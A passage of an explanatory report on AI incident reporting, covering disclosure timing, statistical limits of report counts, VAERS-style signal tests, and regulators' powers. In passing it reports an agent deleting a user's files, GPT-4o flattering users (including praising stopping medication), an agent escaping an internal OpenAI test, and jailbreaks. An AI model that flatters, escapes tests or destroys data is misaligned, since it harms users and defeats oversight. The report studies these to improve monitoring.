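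Matt Shumer's post about his lost files belongs in the first group. Delaying it would have protected hardly anyone, because the agent deleted the files without an attacker's involvement. If a similar flaw wiped three people's files a day, and half of them would have used a sandbox after a warning, then delaying the warning by 90 days would mean about 135 people lost files they could have kept.

Fixes can also take longer for AI than for ordinary software. Wei and Heim note that unsafe model behaviour is probabilistic and harder to remove than a security hole, which developers can patch. A company may make a dangerous answer rarer without eliminating it, so a rule against publishing before the flaw is fixed could keep users uninformed indefinitely.

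In its policy, Anthropic asks researchers not to tell the public or any third party about a vulnerability until they have written notice from the company. It also supports their right to publish and says it wants only to coordinate the timing, but it sets no deadline for giving that notice. The missing deadline matters most when a company does not engage. Barton-Cooper got only an automated reply from xAI about his jailbreak, and a researcher who had promised to wait for such a company's permission might wait forever. A deadline agreed in advance, with extensions for a stated reason, would give the developer time to work on a fix without letting it postpone publication by staying silent.

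## What counts of reports can and cannot show

Once a reporting system has collected enough reports, people will want to use them to judge whether AI is becoming more dangerous. Counting them is the obvious way to start, but the count depends on several things at once:

**reports = uses × rate of harm × chance that someone reports the harm + false reports**

The rate of harm is the number of harms divided by the number of uses, the denominator. False reports include hoaxes and mistakes, such as blaming a chatbot for an illness that had another cause.

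Suppose a chatbot has 100 million uses in January and harms someone in 20 out of every million, which makes 2,000 harms. If people report 5% of these and also send 20 false reports, the total is 120. By June the total has doubled to 240, for any of the following reasons:

| Explanation | Uses | Harms per million uses | Share of harms reported | False reports | Total reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
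| January, for comparison | 100 million | 20 | 5% | 20 | 120 |
| More use | 200 million | 20 | 5% | 40 | 240 |
| More willingness to report | 100 million | 20 | 11% | 20 | 240 |
| A wave of false reports | 100 million | 20 | 5% | 140 | 240 |
| A safer chatbot with many more users | 300 million | 10 | 6% | 60 | 240 |
| A more dangerous chatbot | 100 million | 44 | 5% | 20 | 240 |

Someone who sees only the totals cannot tell these cases apart, and the chatbot has become more dangerous to use in only one of them. For the same reason, the 4.9-fold rise in incidents that the Loss of Control Observatory recorded does not show that agents became more likely to misbehave.

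If use doubles while the rate of harm stays constant, the number of people harmed also doubles, for example from 2,000 to 4,000. This matters to hospitals and regulators even though each user faces the same risk as before.

### The missing denominator

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate use from harm for one of the most serious problems with chatbots. It estimates how often chatbots encourage suicidal thoughts, or fail to discourage them, in conversations where people in the United States seek support over such thoughts or self-harm.

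| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
| Estimated conversations of this kind | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Harmful responses per conversation | 60% | 33% | 0.55 times |

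By the estimates, more conversations went wrong in 2025 but any given conversation was less likely to, whereas the databases' figures suggest a rapidly growing danger. The database entries are also hard to add up. Most of the OECD monitor's 77 entries were duplicates or general stories about chatbots, and only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed these. Some of the AI Incident Database's 12 entries describe patterns across many users, and the researchers' software estimated that the 12 together represent between 10,014 and 110,025 harms.

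The estimates rely heavily on figures from OpenAI. In October 2025 the company said that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied that share to every month of both years and to every company's chatbot. They also used OpenAI's test results, which suggested that its default model gave undesired answers about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. OpenAI ran those tests on "challenging" conversations, so the rates of undesired answers may be too high for ordinary ones.

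The entire fall in the rate of harm therefore comes from a company's tests of its own product. After accounting for uncertainty, the researchers estimate a 59% probability that use rose while harm per conversation fell, a 10% probability that both rose, and a 32% probability that the data are inconclusive. They could not classify the trend for cyberattacks and deepfake scams, partly because attackers do not report failed attempts.

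### How VAERS finds signals in incomplete reports

Vaccine safety specialists have worked with similar gaps since the early 1990s. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and Food and Drug Administration run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). Patients and their relatives can report any health problem that follows a vaccination, and manufacturers and health professionals must report some of these problems.

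CDC's *Advisory Guide to the Interpretation of VAERS Data* encourages doctors to report every health problem that follows vaccination, whether or not they think the vaccine caused it. Many reports will therefore describe coincidences, since some of the millions of people who get a vaccine would have fallen ill that week anyway. The reports are unverified, many illnesses are never reported, and VAERS has no comparison group of unvaccinated people. According to CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*, the number of people who received a vaccine is also usually unavailable, though it was available for COVID-19 vaccines during the public health emergency.

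The chance that someone reports a problem also varies. *Myocarditis and Pericarditis following COVID-19 Vaccination* notes that serious illnesses are more likely to be reported to VAERS than minor ones. Policy can change that chance. *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (Alvarado, 2026) describes a US government plan from October 2026 that would reimburse doctors who report suspected side effects. If the payments work, reports will rise even with no change in vaccine safety. The physician Jake Scott argued in a CIDRAP opinion piece, *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*, that the new system would produce worse evidence.

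A change in which reports the published files include can inflate a count. Until May 2025, the public VAERS data contained only the first report for each combination of patient, vaccine and dose. The files now include later reports about the same patient, so someone who counts every row may count one illness several times.

Because they rarely know how many doses people received, analysts often compare shares of reports instead. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the share of a product's reports that concern a particular problem, divided by the same share for other products. The invented table below applies it to the pharmacy chatbot that gave the wrong advice about missed tablets:

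| | Dangerous medical advice | All other problems | Total reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy chatbot | *a* = 30 | *b* = 170 | 200 |
| Other chatbots | *c* = 90 | *d* = 2,910 | 3,000 |

PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c* / (*c* + *d*)] = 15% ÷ 3% = 5

Dangerous advice accounts for 15% of the complaints about the pharmacy chatbot, five times its share of the complaints about the other chatbots. This comparison doesn't require knowing how many people use each chatbot. If the pharmacy chatbot had twice as many users, or if its users were twice as likely to report every kind of problem, the 30 complaints about dangerous advice and the 170 other complaints would both double, and the share would still be 15%.

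*Safety profile of Japanese encephalitis vaccines* uses the reporting odds ratio, (*a*/*b*) ÷ (*c*/*d*), which is closely related to the PRR. In the chatbot example, it is 5.7. The study calculates the ratio only if there are at least three reports of the problem with the vaccine, and treats the result as a signal if the whole 95% confidence interval is above 1. The chatbot's interval is about 3.7 to 8.9, so its result would count as a signal.

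A signal of this kind is only a reason to investigate, because several things besides a dangerous product can produce it. People ask a pharmacy's chatbot mostly about medicines, whereas they ask other chatbots to write emails and plan holidays. Medical mistakes would therefore probably make up a larger share of complaints about the pharmacy's chatbot, even if it answered medical questions better than its competitors. *Post-marketing safety profile of meningococcal group B vaccines* describes the same problem with vaccines, since people who receive a particular vaccine may differ in age and health from people who receive other vaccines.

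Publicity can also create a signal. Suppose a news story tripled the number of people who reported the pharmacy chatbot's medical mistakes. Without the story, there would have been 10 such reports out of 180, and the PRR would have been only 1.9.

Some signals arise purely by chance. An analyst who compares 1,000 pairs of products and problems should expect about 25 signals even if there is no real difference in any of them. *Temporal and disproportionality analysis of vaccine-associated Guillain-Barré syndrome* guards against this by requiring four statistical methods to agree. This removes some signals that appear only because of how one method calculates them, but all four methods use the same reports and are affected by the biases in those reports.

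The PRR can also miss a dangerous product. If a chatbot made every kind of mistake twice as often as its competitors, each kind would still make up its usual share of the complaints, and the PRR would be 1. To find out what caused a signal, an investigator needs other evidence, such as medical records of people who did and did not receive a vaccine, or repeated tests of the pharmacy chatbot alongside other chatbots.

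### Comparing a group's reports with its share of users

If the administrator of a reporting system knows who uses a product, the reports can support a stronger conclusion. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the users to find groups that a system harms more than average. For example, a lender's algorithm might reject qualified applicants of a particular race more often than other qualified applicants.

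A group with 10% of the users and 17.5% of the reports sends 1.75 times as many reports per user as the average. There are two possible reasons: the system may harm its members more often, or they may send more reports for each harm. These two factors multiply:

share of reports ÷ share of users = relative risk × relative reporting

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. Relative reporting is the group's number of reports per harm divided by the average number, with false reports included. Dividing both sides by relative reporting gives:

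relative risk = (share of reports ÷ share of users) ÷ relative reporting

Suppose the group is over-represented among the reports by a factor of at least β, and its relative reporting is at most *b*. The right-hand side is smallest when both are exactly at these limits, so the relative risk must be at least β/*b*. In the paper's example, the group is over-represented 1.75 times and sends at most 1.25 times as many reports per harm as the average. Its relative risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4, so it suffers harm at least 40% more often than average.

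For example, suppose a million users suffer 10,000 harms and send 1,000 reports, or one report for every ten harms. The group has 100,000 of those users and sends 175 of the reports. If it sends one report for every eight harms, its 175 reports correspond to 1,400 harms, compared with the 1,000 that 100,000 users would suffer at the average rate.

The method's main advantage over a raw count is that it doesn't require knowing what share of harms goes unreported. It requires only a limit on how much reporting differs between groups, which has to come from a source other than the reports. If the group might send twice as many reports per harm as the average, the lower bound on its relative risk falls to 1.75 / 2 = 0.875, so its risk could be below average.

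### Checking after every report

A reporting system should raise an alarm as early as it can, which means checking the figures each time a report arrives. Ordinary significance tests are unreliable when used this way. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm has that chance each time it is run, so anyone who keeps checking will almost certainly get a false alarm eventually.

Dai and colleagues use sequential tests, which remain valid however often someone checks the data. Their betting version works as if a gambler started with $1 and bet, before each report, that it would come from a particular group. The bets are fair if the group's true share of reports is exactly β times its share of users. If the true share is that or lower, the gambler cannot expect to make money, and the chance of ever turning $1 into $100 is at most one in 100. Large winnings are therefore strong evidence that the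 group's share of reports is more than β times its share of users.

Suppose the group has 10% of the users and β is 2, so the bets are fair if the group sends 20% of the reports. One possible bet multiplies the gambler's money by 1.4 when a report comes from the group and by 0.9 when it does not. At 20%, the gambler breaks even on average, because 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1. If the group sends 40% of the reports instead, the money grows by about 7% per report and reaches $290 after roughly 80 reports. In the real test, the size of the bets changes as reports come in.

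The target must be $290 if the test covers 29 groups at once and the overall chance of any false alarm is to stay below 10%. Each group then has at most a one in 290 chance of a false alarm. Covering 290 groups would raise the target to $2,900, which the gambler in this example would reach only about 32 reports later.

### Young men and myocarditis

COVID-19 vaccines raise the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, among young men. Doctors first noticed individual cases in early 2021, and later studies identified the group at greatest risk. Dai and colleagues ran their tests on the myocarditis reports in VAERS, in the order in which they had arrived, to see how soon the pattern would have appeared. They divided vaccinated people into 29 groups by age and sex. The betting-style test gave these results:

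| β | Men aged 18 to 29 | Boys aged 12 to 17 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | After 61 reports (March 23, 2021) | After 241 reports (May 8) |
| 2.5 | After 69 reports (March 28) | After 259 reports (May 11) |
| 3 | After 80 reports (April 5) | After 302 reports (May 15) |

The numbers include all reports of myocarditis, in people of every age and both sexes. The alarm for boys came later, partly because US regulators did not authorise a vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds until May.

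This is impressive for so few unverified reports, but the researchers knew from hindsight to look at myocarditis. The early case studies might have led a VAERS analyst to look at it too. The researchers also had vaccination figures by age and by sex, which they multiplied together to estimate the size of each group.

The researchers chose β = 2 for the alarm by assuming that no group sends mistaken reports at more than twice the average rate for all reports. If that assumption holds, a group that is over-represented by more than a factor of two must include some genuine cases. The alarm does not establish how many young men developed myocarditis or that the vaccine caused it.

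In a second experiment, closer to the decisions that AI systems make, Dai and colleagues simulated which of about 183,000 rejected mortgage applicants at three large US lenders would complain. They counted applicants as harmed if they were rejected despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio, and could calculate each group's true risk from the full data. In one simulation, people with weaker finances were more likely to complain, so many complaints came from people who had not suffered this harm.

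With β at 1.6, a quick approximate test raised its first alarm after 271 complaints on average, but the groups it identified had a true risk only 5% above average. This β is meant to find groups with at least 20% more risk than average, provided that no group sends more than a third more reports per harm than the average. In this simulation, one group sent 2.7 times as many. The betting-style test needed 1,688 complaints, but the groups it found had an average risk 71% above normal. More evidence helped here, but it can't guarantee the right answer if the assumption about reporting is wrong.

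### What AI reporting lacks

An AI company could run the same tests on complaints about its chatbot. An outsider would lack most of what made the vaccine example work:

| What vaccine analysts had | Nearest equivalent for AI | Where it is now |
|---|---|---|
| Number of vaccinated people by age and sex | Number of users by age, language or type of task | With developers and deployers, which may not know their users' ages |
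| A record of which vaccine each person received | The model version and system prompt behind each answer | Mostly with companies |
| A single national reporting system | A shared place for reports about each AI system | Reports are spread across companies, databases and social media |

The groups in the test can also be defined by which version of a product people used. Dai and colleagues suggest that a group could be everyone who received a particular batch of a medicine, which might reveal a manufacturing fault. Versions of a chatbot can be compared in the same way. If a new version handles 10% of conversations but attracts 40% of the complaints, it is over-represented by a factor of four. Outsiders may be able to count the complaints, but only the company knows what share of conversations each version handles.

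*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes the kind of system that could collect suitable reports. In aggregated individual reporting, people affected by one AI system report their own experiences with it. An administrator decides beforehand which patterns would call for action, then combines the reports over time to learn how the AI system behaves. VAERS meets this definition. The CFPB's complaint system falls short because it focuses on getting each complaint answered and does much less with the patterns across complaints.

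Existing AI incident databases do not qualify either, because they collect news events involving any AI system and show little about how often a particular chatbot fails. Dai and colleagues knew of no public system for AI in mainstream use that met their definition.

Social media has occasionally served as a partial reporting system. When an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, so many people posted examples on X that OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues think likes and reposts worked as a crude way to aggregate these reports. The problem was also unusually easy to notice and funny to share. A failure that affects only a few users, or only those who write in a less common language, would be much less likely to spread this way.

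Posts can reveal slower trends too. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) found that posts on that Reddit forum about personal attachment to ChatGPT, and about using it for therapy, began to grow much faster when OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. An analyst could have spotted this almost as it happened. But the forum has no denominator either, so the posts cannot show what share of ChatGPT's users became attached to it. They also cannot establish whether the new model was the cause.

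Who runs a reporting system affects what its reports can show. A developer knows how many people use each version but might ignore or conceal an embarrassing result. A nonprofit would not have that conflict of interest, but it would also lack user figures. An organisation that buys an AI system has some of the advantages of both. Dai and colleagues cite a hospital system that collected clinicians' comments on an AI tool for writing up medical appointments. A hospital can count the appointments in which its staff use the tool, so it could calculate the rate of reported errors without data from the developer.

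Developers could also give outsiders a denominator without sharing any conversations. Monthly figures for the share of use by model version, country and broad age group would be enough for many of these comparisons.

### Phases instead of rates

Where nobody can calculate a rate, it may still be possible to judge roughly whether a type of harm is spreading. Abraham and colleagues adapted this idea from public health agencies, which had to make decisions during the COVID-19 pandemic with late and incomplete case counts. They propose six phases:

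1. No evidenced occurrence: nobody has recorded an incident, though some may have happened.
2. Rare occurrence: incidents appear now and then, at a very low rate.
3. Rapid expansion, unmitigated: incidents grow faster than use, and no effective controls exist.
4. Endemic, unmitigated: the rate is high and steady.
5. Endemic, mitigated: incidents continue, but controls have made them rarer and less severe.
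6. Rare, mitigated: incidents are few and minor because the controls work.

A type of harm can also move backwards if a control stops working.

The researchers tested whether a statistical model could identify the phase from news-based data. They compared the AI Incident Database with California's records on self-driving cars, which are unusually reliable because the state requires companies testing the cars to report every collision within ten days and their mileage each year. The monthly counts from the two sources had a correlation of only 0.12, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. The phases the model derived from each source matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

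The database's count of incidents also did not show a possible decline in the rate per mile. The count was almost flat between late 2020 and late 2024, while the number of incidents per million miles fell, though the fall was small enough to be due to chance.

Abraham and colleagues concluded that experts should choose the phase, using the model's output and their knowledge of the industry. To demonstrate this, they read the database's reports and picked out three turning points: the first incident involving Waymo's cars in 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. Two of these matched important changes in the official data, but the paper had already analysed those data, so the test was not blind. The turning points also reflect how many cars were on the road, and the researchers acknowledge that these points do not show whether each car became safer.

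Deepfake use was harder to measure because no official record of it exists, so the researchers instead counted how many people had bookmarked eight deepfake tools on GitHub. This measures interest among programmers, who may be quite different from the people committing fraud. In the model, the risk rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. Under the six-phase rules, the later period would count as "endemic, mitigated", but the researchers called it "unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any measure reduced the underlying problem. Their reasoning is sensible, but it means the label a policymaker sees depends on a judgement that did not come from the data.

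### Estimating the incidents that nobody recorded

Ecologists have a way of estimating what they have not counted, such as the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, tag them and release them, then catch a second batch and count how many already have tags. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains the method, called capture-recapture, and notes that researchers have also used it to estimate the number of faults in software. The simplest version is:

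*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of items on two lists, *m* is the number on both, and *N* is the estimated total.

Suppose users have reported 200 incidents in which an AI agent destroyed a company's data, insurers have recorded 150, and 30 appear on both lists. The users' list contains 30 of the insurers' 150 incidents, or 20%. If it also contains 20% of all incidents, the total is 200 / 0.20 = 1,000. Together, the two lists contain 320 different incidents, so 680 would be missing from both.

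This works only if being on one list doesn't change an incident's chance of being on the other. Lists that draw on the same news stories break that assumption. Suppose there are again 1,000 incidents, but journalists cover only 250. One database records 200 of these, and another independently records 150. The first has 80% of the covered incidents, so it will have about 80% of the second's 150, or 120. The formula then gives 200 × 150 / 120 = 250, which is the number of incidents in the news and leaves out the other 750.

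Comparing the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC or the OECD monitor would at best give an estimate of how many incidents reached the press, because all three depend mainly on news coverage.

Poor matching causes the opposite error: if nobody recognises that the same incident appears on both lists, *m* is too small and the estimate is too high. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compared AIAAIC, which had 905 entries in May 2024, with the AI Incident Database, which had 657, and found that they recorded different data fields. If an analyst matched 300 entries, the formula would give a total of about 1,980. If the analyst found only half of those matches, it would give about 3,960. AIAAIC also has a broader scope, so some of its entries could never have had a match.

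Nothing in the estimate shows when its assumptions have failed. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested a three-list version on AI agent logs for which the true number of actions was known. The experiments removed some entries and then estimated how many actions had taken place. In one setting, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true number about 95% of the time, as they should, when exact identifiers linked the entries, but only 40% of the time when entries were matched by what the action had done.

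Uneven losses made the intervals even less reliable. When the logs lost certain kinds of action 1.2 times as often as the rest, the intervals contained the true number only 19% of the time. They were barely wider than before, so an analyst would have had no reason to distrust them. In an incident database, the equivalent would be a type of harm that victims are a little less willing to report.

More complex models can account for some of these problems. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) sorts incidents into hidden classes to adjust for factors, such as severity and weather, that make several sources likely to report the same event. It estimates that existing records cover about 62% to 81% of deaths and 53% to 72% of fatal incidents. The sources may still be partly dependent, however. The records may also name only the first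 few sources that reported an incident, which would understate the overlap between sources and overstate the number of missing incidents.

For AI, the most informative comparison would use lists compiled from different kinds of sources, such as users' reports and hospital records. Severe cases would still be more likely to appear on both, which would tend to make the estimate too low. Someone would also have to match the records using details such as names and exact dates, which a careful reporting system removes to protect people's privacy.

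## Who acts on a report

A report can warn other users on its own, but correcting an AI system takes someone who controls it or has authority over the company that does. Reports may go to the company, to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, or to a government office. These recipients have very different powers, and several cannot force a company to act.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

A company can act fastest because it can change a hosted model for every user at once. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o overly flattering. Users soon posted examples of ChatGPT praising bad ideas, including a widely shared case in which it praised a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI adjusted the system prompt late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

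On May 2, OpenAI published an account of the episode, including what it knew before the complaints. Its automated tests had looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the favourable results and launched it. None of the tests it used to decide on a launch measured flattery. OpenAI had also trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought might have weakened the part of the training that had kept flattery in check.

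The complaints added a judgement missing from OpenAI's figures. A thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer, and people often like flattery, but someone who posts a screenshot can explain why a pleasing answer is bad for the person who gets it. OpenAI was also watching its usage data that weekend, and its account does not separate the effect of the complaints from that of the data. It might have withdrawn the update without the complaints, perhaps some days later.

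Nobody could have forced OpenAI to do this, but the fix was easy because the previous version still existed, and public embarrassment was growing. Neither condition applied to Barton-Cooper's private report to xAI, since jailbreaks are hard to remove and few people knew about the one he reported.

### What a coordinator can do

A coordinator is most useful when a flaw affects several companies. According to Carnegie Mellon University, CERT/CC's specialists review AI reports with an AI security response team from the same institute, and they can arrange disclosure with vendors and integrators as well as developers. Lauren McIlvenny, who directs the institute's threat analysis, says that a person who finds a problem in one model usually doesn't check whether other companies' products share it.

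CERT/CC can then give the flaw a CVE ID, a number in an international catalogue of vulnerabilities, and publish a "vulnerability note" about it. Security teams at different companies can use the number to confirm they are discussing the same flaw, and customers can check the note to see which products the flaw affects.

CERT/CC is part of a university research institute, and no law lets it inspect a company, fine it or order a repair. It can pressure vendors by publishing the flaws in their products. Its general policy is to publish after 45 days whether or not the vendor has a fix, though it can change the timing in unusual cases. A vendor that ignores its messages therefore knows roughly when customers will learn about the flaw.

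That pressure is weaker for hosted AI systems than for ordinary software. A company that runs a vulnerable program on its own computers can read the note and install an update, but a chatbot's users can only stop using it or avoid a risky feature until the developer acts.

### California's public channel

California's SB 53 places duties on developers and also lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The office's web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a portal where people can do this confidentially. According to the text of the law reproduced by CounselStack, public reports cover the same four items as developers' reports: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a frontier model.

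The form is short, but an outsider will struggle to complete it. Most people could give a date and a description, but usually only the company knows enough to explain why an incident qualifies or to say whether it involved internal use. Even Hugging Face could not have completed the form when it disclosed the break-in, because it did not yet know that the agent had escaped from an internal test at OpenAI.

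The law requires the office to review reports from developers but only permits it to review those from the public. The office has no duty to reply to the person who reported. The office or the attorney general may pass reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The reporting provisions don't let the office demand a company's logs or order changes to its models. If a citizen's report revealed that a large developer had failed to report an incident, the state could seek a penalty for that failure.

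The public will learn little about how the channel works. The exemption from public records law also covers citizens' reports, and the yearly summary that starts in 2027 has to cover only incidents the office has reviewed, so it can leave unreviewed citizens' reports out of even its counts. The law does not require a separate count of reports from the public, or any figures on use of the portal before the first summary.

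### New York, the EU and Washington

New York will have a similar channel when the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that the state must give the public a way to report critical safety incidents. Incident reports are again exempt from public records law, and the first anonymised summary is not due until 2028. The act gives individuals no new right to sue, so someone whose report the state ignores cannot sue the company under it.

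Both states have separate channels for people who work in AI. An employee can describe a failed internal test that no outsider could see, but needs legal protection more than most users do. California's SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer who came across a danger while working on something else might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has invited AI workers to report unsafe conduct confidentially, according to Laguerre (2026), in *New York Opens Portal for Unsafe AI Reports*. These channels are of little use to a user like Matt Shumer, who saw only what an agent did to his own files.

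The EU's AI Act allows a broader range of complaints. Since August 2, 2026, Article 85 has allowed any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act to complain to a market surveillance authority, an office that checks whether products meet EU rules. The complaint does not have to involve a death or injury. The authority must take it into account and handle it under its own procedures, but the article does not entitle the complainant to an investigation or a decision.

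Unlike California's office, those authorities can require documentation from a provider and, if a system breaks the rules, order the provider to correct it or take it off the market. Many users would struggle to find a rule that the company has broken, because the Act does not generally forbid wrong answers or deleted files. In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems, which authorities cannot enforce until they apply.

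In the United States, people can complain about a chatbot to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices. The FTC adds complaints to a database that it shares with other law enforcement agencies, but it does not resolve individual cases. Wired used a public records request to obtain about 200 complaints mentioning ChatGPT that the FTC had received up to August 2025. Some were about ordinary matters such as cancelling a subscription. In others, people blamed the chatbot for their own or a relative's delusions or paranoia.

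Two hundred complaints is very few for a product with hundreds of millions of users, which suggests that few people think of the FTC when a chatbot harms them. But a journalist could get these complaints through a public records request, whereas California and New York exempt reports of critical safety incidents from such requests. The FTC can also compel companies to answer questions. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions. It is unclear whether the complaints influenced that decision.

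A federal bill, H.R. 9333, would go further. McGregor describes it as an attempt to define terms ranging from hazards and vulnerabilities to accidents and misuse, and to create a path to federal incident reporting that starts with voluntary measures. He expects a difficult political fight over the definitions and thresholds. Governments have never systematically tracked the harms software causes, and he points out that the Consumer Product Safety Commission's power to publish information about dangerous products was hard-won and is still contested.

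### Complaints about Tesla's driver assistance

Car safety regulation provides the fullest test of what a government can do with public reports. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) receives complaints from vehicle owners. Since 2021 it has also required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance, so it can compare public complaints with mandatory company reports.

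On October 7, 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and changes lanes but requires the driver to pay attention at all times. Drivers had complained that it ran red lights and moved into lanes of oncoming traffic. The investigation covered about 2.9 million cars. The opening notice, NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), counts the evidence by source:

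| | Owners' complaints | Company crash reports and news articles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 44 | 14 | 58 |
| Crashes | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| Incidents with injuries | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| People injured | 5 | 18 | 23 |
| Deaths | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 14 incidents in the middle column came from 11 company reports and three articles, which NHTSA lists separately. Owners therefore supplied 76% of the incidents but only 21% of the crashes. Without their complaints, NHTSA would still have known about most of the injuries, but it would have had much less evidence of how often the cars broke traffic law without hitting anything, because companies do not have to report a car that runs a red light without crashing.

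So most of the complaints were about near misses or violations that happened to endanger nobody. A driver can see the red light and the oncoming traffic and has a strong personal reason to want the problem fixed, unlike a user whose coding agent has a dangerous command blocked. Public reporting may be a reasonable way to learn about near misses wherever a person watches the system work and can recognise its mistakes.

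The two sources also helped to explain each other. Eighteen complaints alleged that cars had failed to stop properly or stay stopped at a red light, or had misread the signal. Six company reports described cars that had gone through a red light and crashed. In at least some of these incidents, the car seemed to stop completely before driving into the intersection. Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA consulted the state's police and transport authority and concluded that the problem might be repeatable. By then, Tesla had acted to fix it at that intersection.

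NHTSA was not especially quick to investigate. According to Carrier Management (2025), one of the complaints came from a driver in Houston who told the agency in 2024 that FSD was not recognising traffic signals. The investigation began at least nine months later.

### What NHTSA could demand

By December 3, 2025, the agency had 62 complaints, 14 company reports and four news articles. It sent Tesla a letter, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), that asked for much of what outsiders investigating an AI incident can almost never get:

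- the miles that cars had driven each month with FSD switched on and off;
- the number of related complaints, internal reports, crashes, damage claims and lawsuits that Tesla knew about;
- the software version, location and warnings to the driver in each case, with any logs and video;
- a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first traffic violation;
- every relevant change to the software, with the reasons for it;
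- Tesla's own view of the cause, and whether it planned a recall.

NHTSA can use the mileage to calculate the rate of violations per mile, and the software versions to check whether an update made them more or less common. The timelines could show whether an attentive driver had time to intervene, which matters because Tesla holds the driver responsible. Owners could not have supplied most of this information. A company that fails to answer completely, accurately and on time risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

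Tesla did not refuse NHTSA's information request, but it needed much longer than the deadline of January 19, 2026 allowed. In NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), Tesla explained that a keyword search had left 8,313 records to check by hand, at about 300 a day. Many were unrelated to traffic violations, so this is not a count of incidents, but it gives an idea of how much material a company may have to search when a regulator has 62 complaints. Tesla expected to process only ten incidents a week for the most detailed questions.

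NHTSA gave Tesla another extension in March, until April 13, to hand over its own analyses and its list of software changes, and the two sides agreed to limit that material to the current version of FSD. NHTSA later agreed to accept some crash details as late as April 17, almost three months after the original deadline. A small AI company with poorly organised logs might take even longer.

The investigation was still at its first stage on September 2, 2026, and NHTSA had not ordered a recall, according to Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026). After eleven months, NHTSA had a large body of evidence but had made no formal finding. Tesla released an FSD update the week the investigation became public, but Carrier Management does not connect the update with the violations.

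### How other Tesla investigations compare

Other NHTSA files on Tesla show that the number of complaints does not determine how far an investigation goes.

| Subject | Where the evidence came from | Result by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes while a car drives itself to its owner, opened January 2025 | Owners' complaints and news reports | Closed in April 2026 after software updates, without a recall |
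| FSD crashes in poor visibility, opened October 2024 | Nine incidents, none from owners' complaints | Moved to a more advanced stage in March 2026 |
| FSD traffic violations, opened October 2025 | 58 incidents at the start, 44 from owners' complaints | Still at the first stage in September 2026 |
| Robotaxis speeding in school zones, opened October 2026 | A petition with three videos | NHTSA deciding whether to investigate |

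NHTSA opened the first of these files, *Crash incidents during Actually Smart Summon sessions* (2025), in response to public complaints, without relying on mandatory crash reports. During the investigation, Tesla updated its software to better detect obstacles and blocked cameras and to respond to moving objects such as gates, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). Tesla might have made some of these changes anyway. NHTSA decided that the "low frequency and severity" of the incidents did not justify a recall, as Mexico Business News' *Tesla Probe Closed by NHTSA After Software Updates* reports.

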